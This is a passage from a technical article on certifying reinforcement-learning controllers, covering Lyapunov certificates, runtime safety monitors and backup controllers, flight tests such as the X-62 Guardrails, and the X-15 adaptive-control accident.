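None of these methods can certify the decrease right up to the target, where the rate of change is zero. In Tedrake's example, any piece that contains x = 0 fails, because −x² can be 0 there while the bound on x⁴ is positive. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, its radius is about 0.1 in one recent method, 0.01 in another and 0.000001 in theirs.

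The omission can hide a mistake. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chang and colleagues did not ensure that the policy's action at the target is exactly the one that keeps the system there. The target may then not be an equilibrium, so the claim that the system converges to it is unsound. The system may still end up close to the target, which is enough for many purposes but is a different claim from convergence.

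A separate calculation can cover the gap. For an iron ball held up by a magnet, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal away from the target and a linear approximation close to it, where small deviations decay roughly as e^(−7.5t) or faster.

### What researchers have certified since 2019

Chang and colleagues presented their method in 2019 and applied it to problems such as landing a drone and keeping a wheeled vehicle on a path. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) compared certified regions for an inverted pendulum. The certified region covered 23% of the states they considered with a standard linear controller, 29% with Chang and colleagues' method, and up to 75% with their own.

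Verification has also become much faster. On six systems with two state variables, Li and colleagues needed three or four seconds with an extended α,β-CROWN, while dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extended certification to controllers that receive only sensor readings and have to estimate the rest of the state. Verifying such a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane took 8.9 hours. Shi and colleagues reduced this to 0.8 hours and certified a region 164 times larger by training the networks to have tight bounds as well as to pass at the counterexamples found so far.

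The table shows the largest recent results. The time for Yarbrough and colleagues includes training the certificate, while the other times cover only verification.

| Source | System | State variables | What the check covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Planar drone, full state known | 6 | Convergence, from a region 16 times the previous best | 49 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | Convergence to a small set, from a region of volume 306 (previous best 0.9) | 21 hours |
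| Li and colleagues | Planar drone | 6 | Invariance of one set only | 58 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | Planar drone with disturbances | 6 | Return to a small set | 8 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm with disturbances | 8 | Return to a small set | 9.5 hours |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint robot arm | 4 | Decrease of V for angles within 22.5 degrees | 53 minutes |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic without a controller | 10 | Decrease of V for all infection levels | 77 seconds |

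The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to certify. The epidemic model has ten, but the epidemic dies out by itself, and its certificate took a small fraction of the time needed for the four-variable arm. How a proof treats time also matters. Shi and colleagues model the drone in discrete steps, so they only have to compare V at two successive states. Li and colleagues model it in continuous time, so they have to bound the product of a slope and a velocity, which makes the bounds much looser.

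For the two-joint arm, Yarbrough and colleagues proved that V falls throughout a box of angles and speeds. But a joint at the edge of the box and moving outwards leaves it at once, and nobody has checked V outside. The proof therefore guarantees a return only from the largest level set of V that fits inside the box, which is smaller than the box itself.

Wei and colleagues address one weakness of frozen policies with certificates that allow for any disturbance up to a stated size. V has to fall even if the disturbance pushes in the direction that raises it fastest. In the cart example, suppose there is also an unknown force of up to 0.1 newtons. The rate of change of V is then at most −V + 0.1|p + 2v|, and since |p + 2v| is never more than 2√V, it is at most −V + 0.2√V. This is negative as long as V is above 0.04, so the cart ends up within about 0.23 metres of the target. No one could prove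 convergence to the target itself, because a constant push of 0.1 newtons holds the cart 0.1 metres away.

These methods still can't handle the walking robots that Young and Pugeault tested in 2024. Those robots had 18 state variables, and their SAC and TD3 policies had three layers of 256 units. The largest controller that Yarbrough and colleagues certified has four layers of 64. Their method also assumes that the dynamics are smooth, which is false when a foot hits the ground. Most of the other results are for policies that researchers trained together with the certificate and could change whenever the proof failed, which an engineer who receives a finished policy can't do.

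Better computers will help only up to a point. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU certificate is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Wei and colleagues calculate that, with n state variables, doubling the precision can multiply the number of boxes by 2^n if the program uses only the steepest slope of the function it is checking. Using the curvature as well reduces this factor to 2^(n/2). With eight variables, the factors are 256 and 16.

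### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

A method that needed only recorded runs would avoid both the solver and the model. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, propose such a method, called L-REINFORCE. It uses M runs of T steps each and a candidate function L. Let c be the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum C, and let L be at most α₂c. The theorem has two main conditions:

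average over all steps of [change in L + α₃c] ≤ −ε

T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the system settles into its long-run behaviour. If both conditions hold, along with some assumptions about the system, the theorem states that the average squared distance from the target converges to zero with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂)²), with b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C

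This approaches certainty as M grows, provided that the runs are long enough.

However, no data can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem as stated guarantees nothing. L starts at no more than α₂C and can't become negative, so it can fall by at most α₂C over a run. The first condition requires L to fall by an average of ε per step, which limits the run to at most α₂C/ε steps. But the second condition requires at least (α₂ + α₃)C/ε steps, which is more.

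The experiment has the same problem. Han and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated pole on a cart, using runs of 250 steps. With their settings for the other quantities, the second condition requires runs of more than 150,000 steps. The controller steadied the cart and pole better than a standard algorithm, which is evidence that the training works, but this result doesn't support the guarantee.

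A finite run also can't distinguish a system that converges to its target from one that keeps jittering a millimetre away, because convergence is defined over infinite time. In this experiment the cart could only apply forces of −10, 0 or 10 newtons, which are too coarse to bring an unstable pole to rest exactly upright from most starting states.

Simulating a finite sample of runs can support a weaker claim than a proof. Li and colleagues could not certify their largest system, a drone with 12 state variables, but they simulated more than a million runs from the estimated region of attraction, and all of them converged. If the starting states were a random sample of that region, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million would fail in the simulator. For many purposes that is more useful than a proof for a tiny region. But the failures could all be clustered among states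 that gusts of wind often push the drone into.

Li and colleagues also stopped some training runs for the pole on a cart before the stage that uses counterexamples. All of the controllers from these runs passed the test with simulated runs, but none passed the formal check. When training included the second stage, all of the controllers passed both. The earlier failures may have been in V and not in the controllers, but simulated runs alone could not have shown whether this was so.

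*Actor-critic* methods offer weaker guarantees. They train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to evaluate them. In the Lyapunov version Young and Pugeault describe, the critic learns to approximate a Lyapunov function and the actor learns to choose actions that lower it. The program does this only for the states it visits, so the function may still rise elsewhere. Han and colleagues acknowledge that earlier guarantees for learning without a model, including their own from 2020, relied on infinite data. Such training may well make a policy more stable, and the critic could serve as a first candidate for V, but someone still has to verify the result.

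### Before accepting the word "guaranteed"

A guarantee should specify which property it covers. Li and colleagues used 58 hours of computing to show that their planar drone never leaves a certain set, but this does not show that it returns to its target. Wei and colleagues proved that their system returns to a neighbourhood of the target, so the strength of their guarantee depends on how large that neighbourhood is.

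The region's size also needs to be reported in physical units, such as degrees and metres per second. Shi and colleagues note that a policy can satisfy the decrease condition trivially if the region contains almost no states. For example, if wind regularly tilts a drone by five degrees, a certificate that only covers tilts of up to two degrees is of little use.

The next things to ask for are the model and a bound on its error. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), verifiers must certify a neural controller for a planar drone, but a small network trained to imitate the drone's equations replaces the equations themselves. This is convenient for testing verifiers, but a successful proof would apply to the imitation. It would not cover even the original equations unless somebody also bounded the difference between the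 two.

The proof must cover the policy as the company installs it, including any limits on its commands, delays in its sensors and errors in its estimate of the state. If the company retrains the network, even slightly, the old certificate no longer applies. If the guarantee is probabilistic, the supplier should explain what is random, because a 99% chance that a randomly chosen starting state is safe is different from a 99% chance that the whole certificate is correct.

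Finally, the supplier should hand over the certificate so somebody else can check it. Checking a certificate is usually much faster than producing one. For the two-joint arm, Yarbrough and colleagues needed 53 minutes to find a valid V and 143 seconds to check it.

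## Adding a run-time monitor and a backup controller

An engineer who can't certify a network can still limit when it may act. The system has three parts: the learned policy, a backup controller that someone has proved safe in some region, and a run-time monitor that checks each action before the machine carries it out. The monitor allows the action if the backup controller could still recover afterward. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. Only the backup controller and the monitor need a proof, so a company can retrain the policy without proving recovery again.

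### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. Researchers later used it for neural networks.

The backup controller doesn't have to do the policy's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A delivery drone's backup might only be able to hover and land, which makes it much easier to verify than a policy that has to deliver parcels. The monitor decides when to switch to the backup and when the system is safe and stable enough to switch back, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

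The proof works step by step. Suppose the system starts in a state from which the backup can recover. The policy proposes an action, and the monitor predicts the next state. If the backup could recover from there too, the action goes ahead, and the next step also starts in a recoverable state. If not, the backup acts now, and it will succeed because the previous check established that it could. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) bases a safety theorem on this argument. The argument does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it would also hold for a policy that chose them at random.

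However, the argument proves only that the system *can* return to its target. Guaranteeing convergence requires a further rule that either eventually leaves the backup controller in control or makes the policy decrease a Lyapunov function.

### One check on a braking car

For example, the car from the section on safe regions is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres away. The backup controller brakes fully at 6 metres per second squared, this time without delay. The monitor decides once a second, so it has to check whether the car could still stop in time after a full second of the proposed action.

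If the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car will cover 21 metres in that second and reach 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/12 = 40.3 metres to stop, for a total of 61.3 metres, so the monitor rejects the action. If the policy proposes to keep the car's speed constant, the car needs 20 + 33.3 = 53.3 metres, and the monitor allows it.

After the refusal, a simple switch would brake fully for one second and slow the car to 14 metres per second, although holding speed would have been safe. A monitor that chooses the nearest safe action would instead reduce the acceleration from 2 to 1.68 metres per second squared, which uses exactly 60 metres.

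The required distance depends on the timing of the checks as well as the brakes. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second could allow the same acceleration at any distance above 36 metres, because the next check comes so soon. But if the brakes take half a second to respond, even holding speed for a second requires 63.3 metres, and the monitor has to block that too.

### How different monitors decide

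A *shield* enforces a formal specification, often written in temporal logic, a language for rules such as "the door never opens while the lift is moving". As Goodall recounts, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, for systems with a finite number of states. Suppose a toy car's speed is the number of squares it moves per step, and it can change its speed by one before each move. At speed 2 with no free square ahead, it crashes even if it brakes, so a computer deletes that state from the list of safe ones. At speed 3 with two free squares ahead, braking leads to the deleted state, so the computer deletes this one too. It repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The shield then permits only actions that lead to a remaining state.

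A *control barrier function* works with continuous states. It is a margin h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so it never falls below zero. The constant α determines how fast the system may approach the edge. The filter then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies this condition:

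choose u to minimise (u − u_policy)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For the car, h is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2b). If u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second, the car at 20 metres per second may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 60 metres away. At the same speed, it may no longer accelerate at 53.3 metres, must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more at 43.3 metres, and must brake fully at 33.3 metres. The filter never requires more than full braking as long as h is not negative, so this margin is valid for a car with limited brakes.

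When there are several controls, the filter changes only the dangerous part of the action. Suppose a robot is one metre from a pillar and α is again 1, so it may approach at up to one metre per second. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second towards the pillar and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the pillar to 1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a short formula to compute this correction, so the program does not need an optimiser.

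The barrier condition allows the car to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared from 60 metres away, although the one-second check rejected that action. The condition only limits how fast the margin is shrinking at that instant. If the computer held the acceleration for a full second, the margin would fall to −1.3 metres. With an update every hundredth of a second, the corresponding error is about 0.13 millimetres per step. Yang and colleagues prove for a simple model of motion that the accumulated error approaches zero as the time step shrinks.

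A *predictive safety filter* searches for the action closest to the policy's proposal from which a planned route still leads to a safe set without breaking any limits. The method of Koller and colleagues, described in the section on learning inside a certified region, also keeps such a route available. A version that needs less computation simulates only the backup controller's route instead of searching for one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains that this kind of filter can respect actuator limits and still perform better than the cautious backup alone.

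Before a *reachability filter* is installed, a computer works out, for every state on a grid, whether some sequence of actions avoids failure whatever disturbances occur. The learned policy may act freely inside the resulting set of safe states, and the filter overrides it at the edge. This set is the largest safe region that the model allows, but as with other grid methods, the calculation is practical only for systems with few state variables. *Real-time* reachability instead calculates, during operation, which states the system could reach within a short time.

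In *Recovery RL*, both the monitor and the backup are learned. A network called a safety critic, first trained on recorded examples of failures, estimates the discounted probability that a proposed action will lead to a failure. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a learned recovery policy acts instead. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes this method alongside SAILR, which replaces a proposed action if its estimated future cost is sufficiently higher than the backup's.

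As with cost limits, discounting can hide a distant danger. With a discount factor of 0.95, a certain crash 50 steps away counts as a risk of only 7.7%, so a monitor with a threshold of 10% would allow the action. The backup controller can still prevent the crash if it needs 10 steps to recover, but not if it needs 60.

| Monitor | What the engineer has to supply | Work for each decision | What a proof can cover |
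|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model and a formal rule | Look up the permitted actions | The rule always holds in the model |
| Control barrier function | A margin that the actuators can always keep above zero | A formula or a small optimisation | The system stays in the chosen region |
| Predictive safety filter | A model and a safe set where every plan can end | Solve a planning problem | The system keeps to its limits |
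| Reachability filter | A model and a bound on disturbances | Look up a stored value | The system stays in the largest safe region |
| Recovery RL | Examples of failures | Evaluate neural networks | Nothing without separate proof of the critic and the recovery policy |

Doing more of a monitor's calculations in advance leaves it less to do during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that simple formulas worked out beforehand need very little computation at run time but become too conservative when the certificate they rely on covers only a small region.

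### Shielding with a learned model

Goodall's method, presented in February 2026, learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, so the engineer does not need to know them exactly. The engineer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set in which that controller works.

At each step, the monitor predicts the states the system would reach if the policy acted once and the backup then acted for N steps. The prediction for each future step is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that should contain almost all likely states. The policy may act if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one also lies in the invariant set. Meanwhile, the policy trains on runs simulated with the learned model.

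The probabilities of error at each step add up over the run. With a permitted risk of one in 10,000 per step, the theorem guarantees a safe run of 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the learned model's intervals are reliable. A monitor that relied on random simulations instead would need to run about 46,000 at every step, all without a failure, to support the same per-step risk with 99% confidence.

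Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks and measured a safety probability of 100% on every one at the end of training. In seven tasks, it earned or tied for the highest reward among the programs with a safety probability of 100%. On a version of the cart-pole task where the cart also has to reach a target speed, it earned a reward of only 31, while CPO, an algorithm that limits average cost, earned 152 with a safety probability of 98%.

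Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to give reliable intervals. The method can therefore protect a real machine from the start of training only if it already has safe data from another source.

The proof also has a gap. Goodall calculates the size of the ellipsoids with a formula for a single variable. In the cart-pole task, which has four variables, an ellipsoid that should contain 99.99% of the predicted states contains only about 99.2%. The theorem assumes 99.99%, so its bound does not follow for the program as described. The true risk may still be small, because the whole ellipsoid has to fit inside the safe region and many states just outside the ellipsoid are also safe.

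In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the monitor intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot earned the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright, but nothing for hopping forward. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small region in which it provably works.

### Training with a filter and removing it

Some machines can't run a filter during operation. A walking robot, for example, has little spare computing power and only noisy estimates of its own position. Yang and colleagues therefore use a barrier filter only while the robot trains in simulation. They also add a penalty to the reward whenever the filter has to correct an action the policy proposes. The penalty grows with the size of the correction, so the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

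The idea was tested on a simple simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often the robot succeeded across more than 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

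Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without any protection. The filter had kept it from experiencing the consequences of its mistakes, and nothing in the reward discouraged them. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the gain was about four percentage points when the robot's motion was also randomly disturbed.

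Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in a detailed simulator and tested it without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when the operator's commands would have sent it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where a robot with ordinary training stumbled. The tests show that safety training can carry over to hardware, but they do not guarantee safety. In the simple simulation, switching off the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so engineers should keep the filter when they can.

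### A wrapper that guarantees arrival

A monitor can keep a system safe without ever bringing it to its goal. Malaniya and colleagues address this problem with CALF-Wrapper (November 2026), which combines a trained policy with a *fallback policy* that reaches the goal reliably but slowly. The wrapper chooses between them using the value estimates of the trained policy's critic.

The wrapper first stores the critic's estimate for the starting state. If the estimate for the current state exceeds the stored one by at least a fixed amount ν, the trained policy acts and the new estimate replaces the stored one. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that at step t the trained policy still acts with probability pλᵗ, where p is at most 1 and λ is below 1.

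This rule limits how often the trained policy can act. If the critic's first estimate is −10, its highest possible estimate is 0, and ν is 0.05, the estimate can rise by the required amount at most 200 times. With p = 1 and λ = 0.99, the random exception adds 100 steps on average. Eventually only the fallback acts, and it takes the system to the goal. The proof holds even if the critic's estimates are wrong, as long as they have an upper limit and the fallback can reach the goal from wherever the trained policy leaves the system.

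The next table gives results for well-trained policies under a cautious setting of λ that Malaniya and colleagues recommend. A return closer to zero is better. The wrapper reached the goal in all 100 trials of each task.

| Simulated task | Return of the fallback | Return of the trained policy | Return with the wrapper | Trained policy alone reached the goal | Steps taken by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
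| Pendulum | −373 | −341 | −203 | 77% | 85% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −763 | −625 | −481 | 92% | 85% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −539 | −498 | 100% | 83% |

The combination did better than either of its parts, even though the trained policy supplied only about one action in six. The wrapper took less than 0.3 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor.

With a poorly trained policy, the underwater vehicle still reached the goal every time, but its return fell to −1,889, almost three times as bad as the fallback's. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the system can take to reach the goal. Under the most permissive setting, a pendulum with a poorly trained policy reached the goal within the 200-step limit in only 2% of trials.

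CALF-Wrapper does not enforce constraints, as Malaniya and colleagues state. Its theorem would still hold for the model even if the vehicle hit a rock on the way to its goal. An engineer who needs the vehicle both to stay safe and to reach its goal has to combine CALF-Wrapper with one of the monitors above and prove that the two rules work together.

### Monitors in flight

Aircraft provide the best evidence that this design works outside a laboratory. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots since it entered service in 2014. The system acts only after a human pilot would have reacted, so it rarely interferes with a mission. But it contains no machine learning, and it supervises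 a human pilot rather than a learned policy. The number of rescues also does not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily.

In September 2024, a newer monitor called Guardrails supervised a human pilot on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests during five flights, in which the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the current state and takes the smallest safety margin h along the route. It then blends the two commands:

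command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at h = 3, 37% at h = 1 and all of it at h = 0.

The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the pilot always kept some control in that test. It briefly exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because Guardrails only capped the command and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. Even if the tests were independent and equally difficult, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, at 95% confidence.

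Guardrails has not yet shown how often a monitor would interrupt a learned policy in ordinary flight. The flight logs record λ throughout, but they come from tests that provoked interventions on purpose. Published intervention rates for learned policies come mostly from simulation and are often high. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, report that an earlier shield of theirs was active about 70% of the time on robot arms with many joints.

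### How the design fails and what the logs show

A log that records only accidents will miss most problems with a monitor. The log should also record every proposed action, the action the machine carried out, which controller was in charge, the predicted and measured safety margins, and when the monitor decided and when the machine responded.

A policy can learn to rely on the filter. Suppose a car's policy always commands full acceleration and the filter turns each command into a safe one. The car drives well and earns a high reward, so training doesn't discourage these commands. A sign of this in the training log is that the reward rises while the share of corrected actions stays high. The clearest test is to switch off the filter in a simulator, as Yang and colleagues did. The guarantee still holds while the filter works, but the policy can't keep the system safe if the filter fails. Penalising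 corrections during training reduces this dependence.

An overcautious monitor also produces many interventions, but most of the actions it rejects would have been harmless. An engineer can check this by replaying each rejected action in a simulator and then letting the backup take over. The logged safety margin is also still large when the backup takes over. Guardrails, for example, became active relatively far from the altitude floor. More frequent checks or a backup that works in a larger region would let the policy act more often. Lowering the threshold alone might make the switch too late.

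The two controllers can also alternate. For example, in the one-variable system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the policy might always choose +1 and the backup always correct with −1. If the monitor allows any action that keeps x at or below 4, x swings between about 2 and 4 forever, and the policy acts in roughly one step in five. The system is safe because the backup could recover at any time, but the system never reaches its target. The frequent changes of controller and sudden jumps in the action are visible in the log and can wear out a machine. The usual remedy is to add a second threshold, so that the backup keeps control until x falls below, for example, 1.

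Blending the commands avoids abrupt switches but doesn't always stop the oscillation. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the VISTA bounced gently up and down as λ rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but chose to leave the pilot more control.

If the switch comes too late, the margin keeps falling after the backup takes over and ends below the predicted minimum. The backup may be weaker than the model assumes, or the monitor may be too slow. On the cart-pole task, Goodall reports that selecting an action takes 0.75 seconds with a five-step prediction and 6.5 seconds with 100 steps. A simulator can pause during the computation, but a real pole would fall. The log therefore needs to record the time taken by each stage separately, including the delay before the actuators respond.

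Finally, there may be no backup that works. The turn that Guardrails uses assumes an upright aircraft, so it offers no proven recovery once the aircraft has rolled past 90 degrees. The log shows such a case as a takeover from a state outside the backup's certified region, or as a moment when the monitor can approve neither controller. For this situation on a test aircraft, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) requires a contingency plan in which the system warns the safety pilot, who takes control. This plan helps only if the warning comes early enough for the pilot to recover the aircraft.

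## Testing the assumptions behind a proof

The monitor and the backup controller both depend on proofs. One premise of the argument for requiring such proofs is that testing beforehand cannot find every dangerous state. A short calculation shows how much a test record with no failures can establish.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be so unlikely that we can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest p that we can't reject satisfies

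(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.1% at that confidence level. Ruling out rates ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

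In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the target was a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of human drivers in the United States. The rule of three gives

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

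without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would complete them without a death only one time in 20. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

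Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered a distance comparable to the one in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the cars' software changed during that time. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

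Suppose a company spreads 275 million miles evenly over 25 versions of its software. Each version drives 11 million miles, which on its own rules out only death rates above 27 per 100 million miles, or 25 times the target. Miles driven by older versions are still useful evidence if the company can show that an update made nothing worse. But they can't reveal a fault that the update introduced, and a fault that kills someone every ten million miles on average has a 90% chance of causing no deaths in the first million.

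A controller that keeps learning on the real system is an extreme case, because every policy update creates a new version. The premise about testing is therefore strong for rare and fatal failures, and even stronger for systems that keep changing. It is weak for a frozen policy on a laboratory robot, where one failure in 1,000 runs may be acceptable and an engineer can do 3,000 runs in a few weeks.

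### Moving the risk into the assumptions

A proof can cover states that nobody has tested, but only if its assumptions are true. For any system,

probability of failure ≤ probability of failure if the assumptions hold + probability that they don't

Suppose a certificate limits the probability of failure to one in a million when the stated model error bound holds, and there is a 1% chance that the error bound is wrong. The overall probability of failure could then be as high as about 1%, and a stronger theorem would hardly change that figure. The engineer can reduce it only by testing the error bound.

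Adaptive control, an older field related to reinforcement learning, shows how such assumptions fail. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field's early growth to autopilots of the 1950s. High-performance aircraft fly in such varied conditions that a controller with fixed settings works well in only some of them.

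### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft released from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet. The third one, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. The tail had little effect in the thin air at the top of a high flight, but its effect grew rapidly on the way down. The MH-96 compensated by changing its *gain*, which is how strongly it moved the tail in response to an error. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a set size (NASA, *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*, 1971).

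NASA considered the system better than the fixed-gain controllers of the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. When pitch commands used up all of that speed, none was left for roll.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what happened:

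| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15-3. |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports that computer and instrument warning lights are on. |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned rocking of the wings, and the nose starts to drift slowly to the right. |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells Adams that the aircraft is in "real good shape". |
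| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to swing the tail surfaces to their limits at full speed. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. But they say that the arcing set off the accident, and that managers had not required environmental tests of the experimental equipment. Ground control had clear signs of a malfunction and could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission. Adams also had an extremely high workload, and his main instrument worked in two different modes and had no reliable backup. The evidence suggests that he forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations.

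The adaptive controller therefore didn't start the emergency, but at the end it moved the tail in a way that endangered the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. It had flown 64 times without the loss of an aircraft. By the same calculation as above, that record rules out only loss rates higher than about 4.6% per flight.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that the X-15 crash was the only aerospace accident up to 2014 to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents an alternative controller, designed from a Lyapunov function, that accounts for how far the tail surfaces can move. The X-15's surfaces also reached a limit on how fast they could move, and a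 proof has to include that limit too.

### Proofs of stability for adaptive controllers

Early adaptive controllers often followed the "MIT rule" of 1958, which changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the rule could cause instability, especially if the adjustment lagged behind the error. From the 1960s, researchers instead derived the adjustment from a Lyapunov function. The resulting stability proofs for linear systems date to 1980, according to a 2023 conference talk from MIT.

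For example, suppose an engineer believes that a machine's output y responds to the action u as

dy/dt = −y + 2u

and wants it to follow a reference model, dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the operator's command. The controller uses u = k₁r + k₂y. The ideal gains are k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = −1, but the controller doesn't know the machine's true parameters and so has to find suitable gains itself. With e = y − y_m as the error, it adjusts them at the rates

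dk₁/dt = −re and dk₂/dt = −ye

Now consider the function

V = ½e² + (k₁ − 1.5)² + (k₂ + 1)²

The rate of change of V is −3e², because all the terms containing the unknown gains cancel. V therefore never rises, so the error and both gains stay bounded. If the commands are bounded, the error also converges to zero, but the gains may settle at values other than 1.5 and −1.

### The Rohrs counterexamples

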